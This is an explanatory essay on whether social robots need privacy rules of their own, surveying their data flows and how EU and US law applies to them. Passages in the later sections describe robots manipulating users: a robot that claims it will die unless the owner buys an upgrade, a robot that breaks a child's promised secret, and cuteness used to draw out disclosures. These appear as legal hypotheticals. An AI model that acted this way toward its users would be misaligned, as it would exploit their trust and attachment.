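# Social Robots and Privacy Law: Whether They Need Rules of Their Own, Apart from Other Connected Devices

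## What social robots are and what they record

Social robots are machines with a body that talk with people and respond to them socially, often at home. Companies sell them under the same rules as smart speakers, doorbell cameras and robot vacuums. Some scholars say those rules do not fit. In *Is it always watching?*, an interview study from Duke University, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) call it "essential" to distinguish social robots from such products in law.

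### Robots and connected devices

A social robot is a robot with a physical body, designed to converse with people and behave towards them as a social partner. This excludes phone chatbots, which have no body, and factory arms, which aren't designed for conversation. Bell and colleagues used a similar definition, adapted from Wikipedia, describing a social robot as a physically embodied AI system that interacts with people by following the social rules of its role. They reviewed the home robots on Amazon in February 2024, selected five, and grouped their capabilities into six features: visual recognition, voice recognition, expressive communication, personalization, navigation and mapping, and an internet connection. A product may lack some of these features (Eilik, one of the five, stays on a desk), and scholars disagree about whether any such list could serve as a legal definition.

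A connected device is an everyday product, such as a thermostat, speaker or baby monitor, that collects data and sends it over a network. Together these devices make up the Internet of Things (IoT). Almost all social robots go online, so they belong to it too. The dispute is over whether social robots differ enough from other connected devices to need their own rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, point to two differences. A household robot can move through the rooms unsupervised, while a smart-home device mostly stays where someone put it. The robot can also increasingly carry on something like a human conversation as it moves.

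Several social robots are already on sale. TechRadar's *Forget getting a puppy for Christmas*, a gift guide from November 2026, covers Eilik, the robot pet Loona and others. Some of these recognize their owner's face, and some talk back. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion for older people that can start a conversation unprompted. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) offered NEO, a 66-pound humanoid from the Californian company 1X, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It presented NEO as a housekeeper that also chats, recalls earlier conversations and tracks its owner's progress in language lessons. NEO is not yet an ordinary household product. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported full production at a factory in Hayward, California, with the first deliveries to private customers planned by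 the end of 2026.

### The path of one request

Suppose an eighty-year-old woman asks the robot in her kitchen to remind her to take her blood pressure pill at eight. No single product performs every step that can follow, but the makers of several have published enough to trace most of them.

Astro and ElliQ both monitor sound before the user speaks to them. On Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot, software checks the incoming sound for a wake word. Amazon states that by default the robot neither stores audio nor sends it to the cloud until it detects one, at which point a light on the robot turns blue. ElliQ, a companion robot from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations itself, so it cannot rely on a wake word. According to the company's *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), its cameras and microphones monitor the surroundings to detect whether the user is nearby and whether to speak to her. A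 light ring shows when the microphone is on. The policy's section on audio and video gives no assurance like Amazon's that this background sound stays on the device.

The software may also have to work out who is speaking. EnergizeLab's *Software Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Eilik, states that the robot converts the owner's face into an encrypted template, a digital summary of her features. The template is stored in the robot's own memory, in the owner's home, until she deletes it or her account ends. EnergizeLab says it neither stores nor transmits the original photos or video. The robot also comes with a magnetic cover for the camera. Voice recognition can also identify the speaker, in which case who holds her voiceprint depends on where the matching takes place.

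A robot that has to find a person at a set time needs a map of the home. The trade site The Robot Report notes that 1X has promised "no go" zones that its NEO robot will never enter, and such zones require some stored plan of the home. The plan shows how many bedrooms there are and, combined with the times at which the cameras saw people, can show who sleeps where. The robot's design determines whether the map stays on the robot or goes to the maker's servers, and therefore who holds it.

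The request then leaves the house. A large language model, software that has learned from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it, usually interprets the sentence and composes a reply, and small robots generally rely on one running in a data center. EnergizeLab sends encrypted voice recordings to partners such as Alibaba Cloud, whose data centers may be in the United States, Germany or elsewhere, and says they are deleted as soon as processing is complete. A cloud company therefore briefly holds a recording of the woman's voice on the robot maker's behalf.

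Matic's robot vacuum can do all this too. It moves around the house and has a camera that recognizes pointing gestures. If the optional voice feature is on, the vacuum checks locally for the words "Hey Matic", then sends the spoken command to Google in encrypted form. So far, it is hard to find a difference between social robots and other connected devices that would justify a separate statute.

The two kinds of device differ in what the company keeps. A vacuum has little use for a command once the floor is clean, but a companion robot needs to retain information from one day to the next, so makers advertise memory as a feature. NEO carries context from one conversation into later ones, and Fatmi (2026), in *EBO Max review*, recommends a family robot by the Chinese firm Enabot partly on the ground that it learns more the longer people use it. On ElliQ, the pill reminder can become part of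 a medication record, stored alongside whatever the user has reported about her sleep, meals, water intake and blood pressure. Intuition Robotics keeps that record with outside cloud storage providers. A caregiver whom the user has linked to her account may also see the medication routine. After she stops using the service, the company keeps her personal information for at least six years, though it promises to delete it earlier if she withdraws consent, with exceptions for legal duties and disputes.

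The record also yields facts that the user never stated. The Robot Report describes how ElliQ uses its camera and simple games to assess balance and the risk of a fall, and how it uses ordinary conversation to calculate a score for "instrumental activities of daily living". Clinicians use this measure of tasks such as shopping, cooking and handling money to judge whether someone can manage alone. Bell and colleagues also stress data linkage, the joining of records from different sources or sensors so that they describe one identified person. Somebody would have to join the records from separate gadgets in a home, whereas a social robot's camera, microphone and memory all feed one profile from the start.

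Company employees sometimes operate a robot or talk with its user through it. When NEO does not know a chore, its owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely while seeing through its cameras. Fortune (2026) reported that the employee wears a virtual-reality headset, and that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. Buyers in the first rollout must accept teleoperation by contract, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X says it can blur the faces of people the robot meets, but this would still leave objects such as a pill box on the counter in view. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, may record and transcribe a user's exchanges with its staff, including those through the robot.

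In the last stage, the maker uses the data for training. Ynetnews quoted Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, as saying, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product". Intuition Robotics likewise lists developing and improving its services among its purposes. A company can delete a recording on request, but removing its influence from a model that has already learned from it is much harder. Bell and colleagues warn that such models can memorize personal details and later expose them to other users.

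### Four kinds of privacy

Nearly all of that concerns information, but researchers who study robots use a wider notion of privacy. The usual reference is a 2019 study in which Christoph Lutz, Maren Schöttler and Christian Pieter Hoffmann combined a scoping review (a survey of what a field has published) with expert interviews. They argued that social robots affect physical, psychological and social privacy as well as informational privacy, because the robots act with some autonomy and people can form bonds with them.

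Informational privacy is control over which data about oneself others collect and keep, and what they do with it. Li and colleagues gave families a scenario that shows how easily a person can lose this control. A woman paces her room at night, listing tomorrow's tasks aloud, while the household robot rolls down the hallway to collect the trash. Its long-range microphones are still on to pick up commands. She wants the robot to note one reminder, about a surprise party, but the microphones can also pick up the rest of what she says.

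Physical privacy is control over who comes near one's body and enters one's rooms. A robot that rolls into the bathroom while somebody is undressing violates it, even if its camera is off.

Bell and colleagues describe psychological privacy as control over information about one's own mental states. If a man comes home from a funeral and tells nobody how he feels, but his robot remarks that he sounds sad, he has lost some of that control. Makers advertise robots' ability to detect emotions. Mehrotra (2026), in *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, reported on humanoids that UBTech designed to learn routines and recognize emotions.

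Social privacy concerns bonding and the boundaries people draw between those they confide in and those they don't. A child who treats a robot as a friend may tell it about her parents' quarrels without realizing that a company may be storing the conversation.

Research has not covered the four kinds of privacy evenly. In a later overview, *How Social Robots Affect Privacy*, Lutz, Tamò-Larrieux and Fosch-Villaronga found that the field had become more empirical over time but still put data protection ahead of the physical, psychological and social dimensions. Privacy statutes also focus on data. A data protection authority has many rules to apply when a company stores a medication record for six years, but few when a robot enters a bedroom and keeps no data about anyone. People who think privacy is mostly a matter of data will therefore tend to find existing law more adequate than those who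 take all four kinds seriously.

### Two ways of writing privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is technology-neutral law, which applies to an activity, such as processing personal data, whatever machine carries it out. A company that wants to store the request from the kitchen needs a legal ground, such as the woman's consent or a contract with her. It must tell her the purpose and respond if she asks to see or erase the data. These duties are the same whether she spoke to a robot or to a speaker on the shelf. The United States has no general federal data protection statute. Congress has legislated by sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds healthcare providers and insurers, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Some states, including California,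 give their residents broader rights. Consumer protection law covers much of the rest, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive.

HIPAA may protect the medication record from the pill reminder if a hospital supplies the robot, but it generally does not if the woman buys the same robot herself. Intuition Robotics tells customers on its website that it is HIPAA compliant. It explains in an annex to its privacy policy that its services are not subject to HIPAA, but that it makes its "best reasonable efforts" to adopt the strict rules anyway. Both statements can be true, but if a company breaks a promise to follow HIPAA voluntarily, the main federal remedy is an FTC action for deception, not a penalty under HIPAA.

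There are three positions on how the law should treat social robots. The first is that general law is enough, because duties about handling data and dealing honestly with customers apply to a robot just as they do to a smart speaker. The second is that social robots need their own legal category, with duties that don't apply to connected devices in general. The third is that the law should use feature-based rules, in which an ability such as holding a continuing conversation or carrying a moving camera triggers a duty in any product that has it.

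## The case that European law already covers social robots

The European Union has no statute on social robots, and there is a strong argument that it doesn't need one. A company that sells such a robot in Europe must already comply with at least six laws. They cover what the robot records, how well the company secures it, how safely its parts move and what people who talk to it must be told. None of these duties depends on the label "robot", so a maker can't avoid them by calling its machine a toy or a speaker on wheels. Recital 15 of the GDPR justifies technology-neutral law on the same ground, that rules tied to particular techniques would invite companies to get around them.

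European law also applies to robot makers based outside the Union. The GDPR covers them if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behavior there (Article 3). The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

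European lawyers seem to accept that the GDPR covers household robots. *Applicability of the GDPR on Personal Household Robots* (Gültekin Várkonyi, 2021) describes a fictional robot, Robinsan, whose owner has early Alzheimer's disease. Robinsan orders her medicine, reads her emotions from her face and records family visits for memory exercises. One delivery includes a leaflet about treatment for drug addiction, because the software has put the probability of drug use at 85%. Fifteen experts from data protection authorities and law firms in Finland, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands considered the case, and all of them said that the GDPR applied in full. They disagreed about who had to comply with it, and several doubted that anyone could obtain valid consent, so the study is weaker evidence that the law would work in practice.

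The main duties take effect over several years:

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Legal basis, health and biometric data, design, impact assessment (Articles 6, 9, 25, 35) | 25 May 2018 |
| ePrivacy Directive | Consent before reading or storing information on a user's device (Article 5(3)) | National laws, due by May 2011 |
| Data Act | Information for buyers and access to data (Articles 3(2), 4, 5) | 12 September 2025 |
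| Data Act | Access built into new products (Article 3(1)) | 12 September 2026 |
| AI Act | Bans on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act | Disclosure of AI and of emotion recognition (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | High-risk duties for emotion recognition (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents (Article 14) | 11 September 2026 |
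| Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements (Article 13, Annex I) | 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Health and safety requirements (Annex III) | 20 January 2027 |

### Recording and keeping data

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Article 6 lists six legal grounds for processing, including contract. In the earlier example of the woman who wants a pill reminder, her contract with the company probably covers the reminder, but it does not obviously cover using the recording to train the company's next model. For that, the company would need her consent or a "legitimate interest" that her own interests do not override.

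The reminder also concerns her health. Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and the most likely exception here is explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets "health data" broadly. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even where the customer needed no prescription.

Article 9 also covers biometric data used to identify someone, such as the face template a robot uses to recognize its owner. Emotion data are harder to classify, which matters for robots advertised as empathetic. Pusztahelyi and Stefán (2022), in *Household Social Robots*, point out that the GDPR does not mention emotions. A robot can detect sadness in a voice without identifying the speaker, so the result may fall outside the definition of biometric data. They argue that emotion data still deserve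 the stricter treatment given to data about sexual orientation and ethnic origin. If they are right, the company needs explicit consent or another of Article 9's narrow exceptions; otherwise, it can try to rely on its legitimate interests.

Some of the controller's duties apply before launch. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into the robot's design and to set defaults under which the robot processes only the data each purpose needs. Article 35 requires an impact assessment where the processing is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and explain how the controller will reduce them. A robot that has a camera and keeps health records on thousands of older people would almost certainly need an assessment. If the risk stays high despite those measures, Article 36 requires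 the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. A breach of the basic principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

People can also ask what the software has concluded about them. Scholars long disagreed over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Pusztahelyi and Stefán inferred one from Articles 13 to 15. In 2025 the Court of Justice largely agreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Julia's son, who looked for an explanation of the leaflet and found technical information he could not follow, would have a better case today, though a leaflet in a medicine box may not be serious enough to qualify.

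The ePrivacy Directive protects the device as well as the data on it. A company needs the user's consent before it stores information on equipment connected to a public network, or reads information already there. This rule is the reason websites have cookie banners, but it also applies to a robot's memory, even to a floor plan that doesn't identify anyone. An exception allows access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. That would cover fetching a pill reminder, but probably not uploading a map of the user's home to improve the company's navigation software.

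The Data Act gives users rights over the data their devices generate. Before the sale, the seller must tell the buyer what data the robot will produce, whether it stores them on the device or on a remote server, and for how long. Afterwards, the user can demand the data or have the company pass them to another firm. The company needs a contract with the user to use even the robot's non-personal data (Article 4(13)). According to the recitals, the Act does not cover what a company infers from the raw data, such as a score for the risk of falling, although the person concerned could still request the score under the GDPR. The Act gives users more control over their data, but those who have them passed to another firm end up with more companies holding recordings of their home.

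### Security, moving parts and disclosure

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with a data connection. Makers must sell their robots without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, protect the data on them, let users delete that data permanently, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Some classes of product face stricter checks, but the basic requirements are the same for all. Since September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their robots. Most of the other duties start in December 2027. Until then, a supplement to the Radio Equipment Directive provides some of the same protection. Since August 2025, it has required internet-connected radio equipment to include safeguards for personal data and privacy.

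The Machinery Regulation is the only one of the six written for things that move. Its Annex III requires designers to prevent dangerous contact with people who share a space with the machine, and to take account of the psychological stress that interacting with it may cause. Some autonomous machines must also respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures and facial expressions, which is close to a description of a social robot. But the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives (Article 2(2)), and it is an open question whether a humanoid sold for housework counts as an appliance. If it does, these provisions would cover a robot built for hotel lobbies but not one built for homes.

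Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The official answers in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the exception, so a robot's plastic face may not be enough to qualify.

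This duty does not cover teleoperation. The European Commission explains that it applies where the AI itself communicates with the person, not where a human intermediary does. When a remote worker takes over a household robot, Article 50(1) therefore does not require anyone to disclose that a person is now looking through its cameras. People in the home must rely on the GDPR's general transparency duties (Articles 5 and 13) for that disclosure.

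Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires the "deployer" of an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is running. If a care home keeps a companion robot in its lounge, the care home is the deployer. The European Commission notes that the term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a woman who buys a robot for her own home doesn't have to notify her guests. The robot's maker is the provider, and becomes a deployer only if it also uses the system under its own authority, as it arguably does when it analyzes emotions on its own servers. A commentary on Mondaq suggests that a video game with emotion tracking could show a prominent notice before play, and a particularly clear one for children. A robot could speak such a notice aloud, and a sensible maker would build one in regardless of who legally owes it. The duty doesn't cover software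 that infers sadness from words alone, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice.

### What changed in 2026 and what may change next

The AI Act's heaviest duties do not apply yet. Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk, so providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before they sell these systems. Pusztahelyi and Stefán had urged that each emotion-reading robot be assessed to decide whether it was high-risk, but the final Act classes most of them as high-risk from the start. These duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

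The Omnibus also clarified a concession for products already on sale. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives makers of emotion-reading robots a reason to start selling them before that date. It is unclear how the concession will apply to a robot that receives new software every few weeks.

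The European Union treated machinery separately, taking it out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and telling the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that solely provides assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This branch of the rules therefore covers the software that stops a robot from falling on a child, but not the robot's small talk. The disclosure duties in Article 50 remain in place, though providers of systems already on the market were given a short grace period, until 2 December 2026, to mark synthetic output, such as a generated voice, in machine-readable form.

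The Omnibus on AI left the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in place. A second proposal, which the Commission published on 19 November 2025, would amend both, as well as the Data Act, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, but it is not law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline AI training. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes the same position as a weakening of data protection that opens personal data to AI training. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi,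 called in March for the proposal's outright rejection and noted that the rules on access to users' devices were still unresolved.

The provisions on training matter most for robots, since some makers say they need recordings from customers' homes to improve their products. The episode shows a drawback of relying on general law. Legislators who want fewer cookie banners and more AI training will also change the rules for bedroom cameras, perhaps without considering that effect.

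### Intrusion and attachment

Critics object that these laws protect data but do little about physical intrusion or emotional attachment. Lutz and colleagues found the same emphasis on data in the research. On intrusion, defenders can fairly reply that few robots can enter an occupied bathroom without processing data. A robot that navigates by camera captures images of whoever is in the room, and the GDPR applies even if the software deletes them a second later. The objection still holds for a robot that navigates by touch or a simple distance sensor, and people may mind its presence just as much.

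The AI Act does more to address users' attachment to robots than critics tend to acknowledge. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, if they distort people's behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Italy's data protection authority has also used data protection law, without needing a statute on companions, against Replika, a chatbot that many users treat as a friend or partner. In 2023 it ordered the American company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. But the fine was for failings such as the lack of a valid legal basis and of age checks, not for making users attached to the chatbot.

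The critics are right about robots designed to encourage people to disclose more. All fifteen of Gültekin Várkonyi's experts agreed that the GDPR cannot stop companies from designing them, and some thought it shouldn't. One saw a possible benefit for lonely people, and two thought the matter belonged to consumer protection law. Article 5 of the AI Act requires significant harm, which a widower who tells his robot too much over several years will struggle to show.

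Pusztahelyi and Stefán give the example of a companion robot that tells a child it can keep a secret, then reports what the child said about bullying to the parents. This arguably violates the GDPR's requirement of fair and transparent processing, but the child has no obvious damage to claim for, and the parents may welcome the report. This is a real gap, but it is a poor argument for a robot statute because a chatbot on a tablet can do the same.

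### Who the controller is

The GDPR's duties work well only if it is clear who owes them, and several parties could owe them for a social robot: the company that builds it, the one that supplies the language model, anyone who operates it remotely, a care home that decides which residents get one, and the owner. Eight of Gültekin Várkonyi's experts thought Julia was a controller who should have informed her visitors, although the household exemption frees people from the GDPR for purely personal activities. The lawyers wanted to divide responsibility between Julia and the company, while the officials from data protection authorities doubted that this would work. Two of the Dutch experts contradicted each other. Fifteen specialists agreed that the existing law applies in full but disagreed about whom it binds, which is awkward for its defenders.

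The Court of Justice has at least supplied a method for deciding who is responsible for processing personal data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that an education company with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, although the company received only anonymous statistics. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it held that an online shop, by embedding a "Like" button, became jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and passing them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A court therefore looks at each step of the processing and identifies who decided why and how it would happen.

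The controller of a social robot's data is usually the maker, which chose the sensors, the servers and the purposes. A cloud company that transcribes a user's request on the maker's instructions is a processor, with lighter duties under Article 28. If it keeps the recording to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that use. A remote worker employed by the maker acts for the maker. A care home that picks a robot to watch over its residents probably shares control.

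Unclear boundaries need not hurt the user, either. She can exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers (Article 26(3)), and each company responsible for the damage is liable to her for all of it (Article 82(4)), though the companies can divide the compensation among themselves.

This reply fails for a robot that stores its face templates and maps only in its own memory, where the maker never sees them. The maker may then not be a controller, and the owner can invoke the household exemption. Article 25 binds only controllers, while recital 78 merely encourages manufacturers to take data protection into account. Privacy engineers would approve of this design, but it could leave nobody responsible under the GDPR for a guest's face data. The Cyber Resilience Act closes part of this gap because it binds the manufacturer regardless of who the controller is.

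### Whether the robot should record at all

Security law, however, does little to limit which data a company collects. A company can encrypt a bedroom recording perfectly without having had a good reason to make it. The data minimization rule in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act allows a product to process only the data necessary for its intended purpose, but the manufacturer chooses that purpose. If it sells a companion that gets to know its owner, data about almost anything that happens in the house are arguably necessary. The Machinery Regulation covers injury and stress, and the Data Act mostly covers who can have data that already exist.

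Defenders of existing law answer that the decision to record belongs under the GDPR, and they have a point. The controller must name specific and explicit purposes (Article 5(1)(b)) and justify the recording as necessary in its impact assessment. An authority can also ban the processing (Article 58(2)(f)). Italy's order against Replika shows that an authority will stop a companion product when it sees enough risk.

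But a companion robot's purposes are hard to define. Pusztahelyi and Stefán think data minimization sets only "a slight limit" on these robots, because the robots converse better with more and better data. Robinsan is an example of how purposes can expand. Julia wanted help with her health and memory, but the software also produced a finding about drugs that nobody had requested. That inference existed before anyone could ask her to consent to that use of her data. More consent requests would hardly have helped, because Julia had seen so many that she approved them all without thinking. An Italian expert in the study wanted engineers to confine the robot to its expected purposes, but would also have welcomed restaurant tips based on the contents of the fridge.

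Gültekin Várkonyi concludes that companies must discard results that fall outside the robot's purpose. The article also proposes compulsory training for users, licenses and certification for makers, and a license, valid for at most a year, that anyone buying a household robot would need. These proposals go well beyond technology-neutral law, even though the experts in the same study agreed unanimously that the GDPR applies. Compulsory certification might be workable, but a yearly license to own a robot would be hard to enforce, and hard to justify to buyers who can install a doorbell camera without one.

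## The case that American consumer protection law can do the job

The United States has no counterpart to the GDPR, so the claim that existing American law is enough rests mainly on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Section 5, which Congress widened in 1938, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued that this prohibition equips the FTC to take the lead on household robots. Congress left "unfair" undefined because it expected sellers to keep inventing new tricks, and the FTC moved from print advertising to radio and then television without a new statute. Hartzog expected it to do the same with robots.

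He wrote that people trust robots too easily and grow attached to them, so he did not treat them as ordinary products. He found no settled definition of "robot", but his argument doesn't need one, because it applies to any company that misleads its customers, whether with a humanoid, a vacuum or a software bot.

### Deception

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be enough, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

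Robot makers risk misleading consumers in their advertising. Hartzog describes promotional videos that speed up a robot's movements or show features that don't exist yet. Robotbase sought funding on Kickstarter with a video that simulated better speech recognition than its home robot had. The FTC has long experience with staged demonstrations. It once charged Volvo over a commercial in which a monster truck flattened every car except the Volvo. Somebody had reinforced the Volvo's frame and weakened the other cars.

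In what researchers call a "Wizard-of-Oz setup," a person secretly controls a robot that seems to act by itself. People may tell such a robot things they would keep from a human listener. Hartzog compares the practice to pretexting, or obtaining information by posing as someone else, which the FTC treats as deceptive.

American law may deal with teleoperation better than Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which does not cover it. 1X tells buyers of NEO about its operators in the contract. A litigator writing on Mondaq estimates that these operators supplement 30% to 40% of what NEO does, and asks whether buyers are adequately warned. A contract clause may not be enough. According to Hartzog, the FTC looks at whether a disclosure is prominent, easy to understand, placed where people will look and close to the claim it qualifies, and it doesn't let companies rely on fine print. A robot could instead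 say aloud when an operator is watching.

### Unfairness and attachment

A practice can be unfair even if the company tells no lies. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In one group of cases, the agency used this test against rent-to-own stores that secretly gathered data from computers they had rented out, reasoning that people can't avoid surveillance that is invisible to them.

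By that reasoning, a company whose robot records people without any signal is probably acting unfairly. Boxie, a small robot that MIT researchers designed to coax stories out of strangers, is a harder case. It concealed very little, since it announced that it was making a film and asked people to press a green button if they wanted to take part. But people opened up to it because it was cute. Hartzog asks, but does not answer, whether a robot sales assistant would have to disclose that its cuteness is a tool for extracting information.

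He also imagines a future version of his family's Roomba, with a face and a voice, that has told the family jokes for years. One day it coughs and tells him it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. The FTC has grounds to stop this, because its 1980 policy on unfairness covers sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to consumers' free choice. The policy gives the example of a seller who takes an appliance apart for "inspection" and won't reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract.

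In both examples somebody loses money. The injury is harder to establish when attachment only leads people to reveal too much. Under the 1980 policy, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Hartzog replies that small harms to many people can add up. He adds that a federal judge seemed open to counting non-monetary harm in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. But the judge raised the point only in a footnote and did not decide it.

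In 2023 the FTC went further and accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. But being watched by a stranger is a more concrete injury than becoming too attached to a robot, and Hartzog himself calls manipulative robots the "murkiest" area for the FTC. He and the legal scholar Neil Richards have since argued for a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to use people's data against their interests. That would be a new law, but it would apply to companies in general, not just robot makers.

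The FTC's authority also has limits that are not specific to robots. It does not cover non-profit organizations, so the agency could not act against a charity that misused the companion robots in its nursing home. Nor does it cover private individuals who harm each other outside commerce. Hartzog noted in 2015 that companies were challenging the agency's power over data security in court. An appeals court upheld that power in the Wyndham case later that year, but in 2018 another appeals court threw out the agency's order against the laboratory LabMD as too vague. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual method of winning refunds for consumers.

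### Health data outside HIPAA

Bell and colleagues think American law protects users of social robots poorly, and HIPAA is their clearest example. One person they interviewed was comfortable with a robot in a medical role as long as it stayed within HIPAA. But HIPAA binds only "covered entities" (health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and providers such as doctors and hospitals that bill electronically) and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Robot makers that sell directly to the public are usually neither.

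Some states have passed laws that cover this situation. Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024. It requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting more health data than it needs to provide a service she has requested. If the woman who wants a pill reminder lives in Seattle, the robot's maker can store the time of her pill without asking, but it needs her consent to keep the record for training its software. The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, which would include a score for her risk of falling. If the company breaks these rules, she can sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada has a similar statute, but it doesn't give consumers the right to sue.

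Elsewhere she depends on general state privacy laws, of which the litigator on Mondaq counts about 20. Many require consent for sensitive data, including data about health conditions, but they tend to exempt small companies. Virginia's law applies only to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or of 25,000 if they earn most of their revenue by selling data. The maker of a new companion robot might not have that many customers nationwide. Washington's Act has no such threshold, which makes it a much better answer to Bell and colleagues than the laws of most other states.

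The FTC can act on health data as well. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counseling service, of promising confidentiality and then sharing users' information with Facebook and other advertising companies. It also objected to a seal on the company's website that implied HIPAA compliance. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The FTC could raise a similar objection against a robot maker that advertises HIPAA compliance without being a covered entity.

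But federal policy on health data can change with the administration. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the FTC has rescinded a policy requiring health apps and smart devices to warn users about breaches of their medical data. The policy applied to companies that HIPAA doesn't cover.

### Data from a child and data about a child

COPPA requires companies to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. Bell and colleagues object that it does not regulate data collected about children rather than from them. A household robot could learn a lot about a seven-year-old through its sensors or from other family members, even if the child never used it.

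They are plainly right about one version of this problem. If a father tells the robot that his daughter wets the bed, COPPA doesn't apply because the information comes from an adult. Their argument is weaker when the robot films or overhears the girl herself. The FTC's COPPA rule counts a video or audio file as personal information if it contains a child's image or voice, and the litigator on Mondaq reads COPPA as requiring parental consent even for passive collection. The litigator doubts that current technology can meet that requirement consistently, since the robot would have to recognize a child before recording one. No court seems to have decided whether a robot that films a child in passing collects data "from" her.

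COPPA has another condition that matters for robots sold to the whole family. If a product is not directed to children, COPPA binds its maker only if the maker actually knows it is collecting a child's data. Personalization makes that knowledge easier to prove, because a company whose servers hold a profile with a girl's name, age and face can hardly deny knowing that she is a child.

The FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025. The amendments took effect that June, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The rule now counts biometric identifiers as personal information, including voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns, all of which a mobile robot can capture. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely. They need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC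 has stated that disclosure for training artificial intelligence is not integral. A robot maker must therefore get separate consent from parents before sending recordings of children to an outside company for AI training.

The amendment does not close the gap between data collected "from" a child and data "about" a child, because the word "from" is in the statute, which only Congress can change. The FTC also dropped a proposal to count data derived from a child's voice, gait or face as biometric identifiers. The draft would have come closer than the final text to covering an estimate of a child's mood, for instance.

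### Acting after the harm

Bell and colleagues also criticize the FTC for acting too late. It typically settles with a company that has already done something wrong, requires a privacy program for up to 20 years, and can impose civil penalties only if the company then breaks the settlement. The companies that most need deterring therefore face no civil penalty for a first violation.

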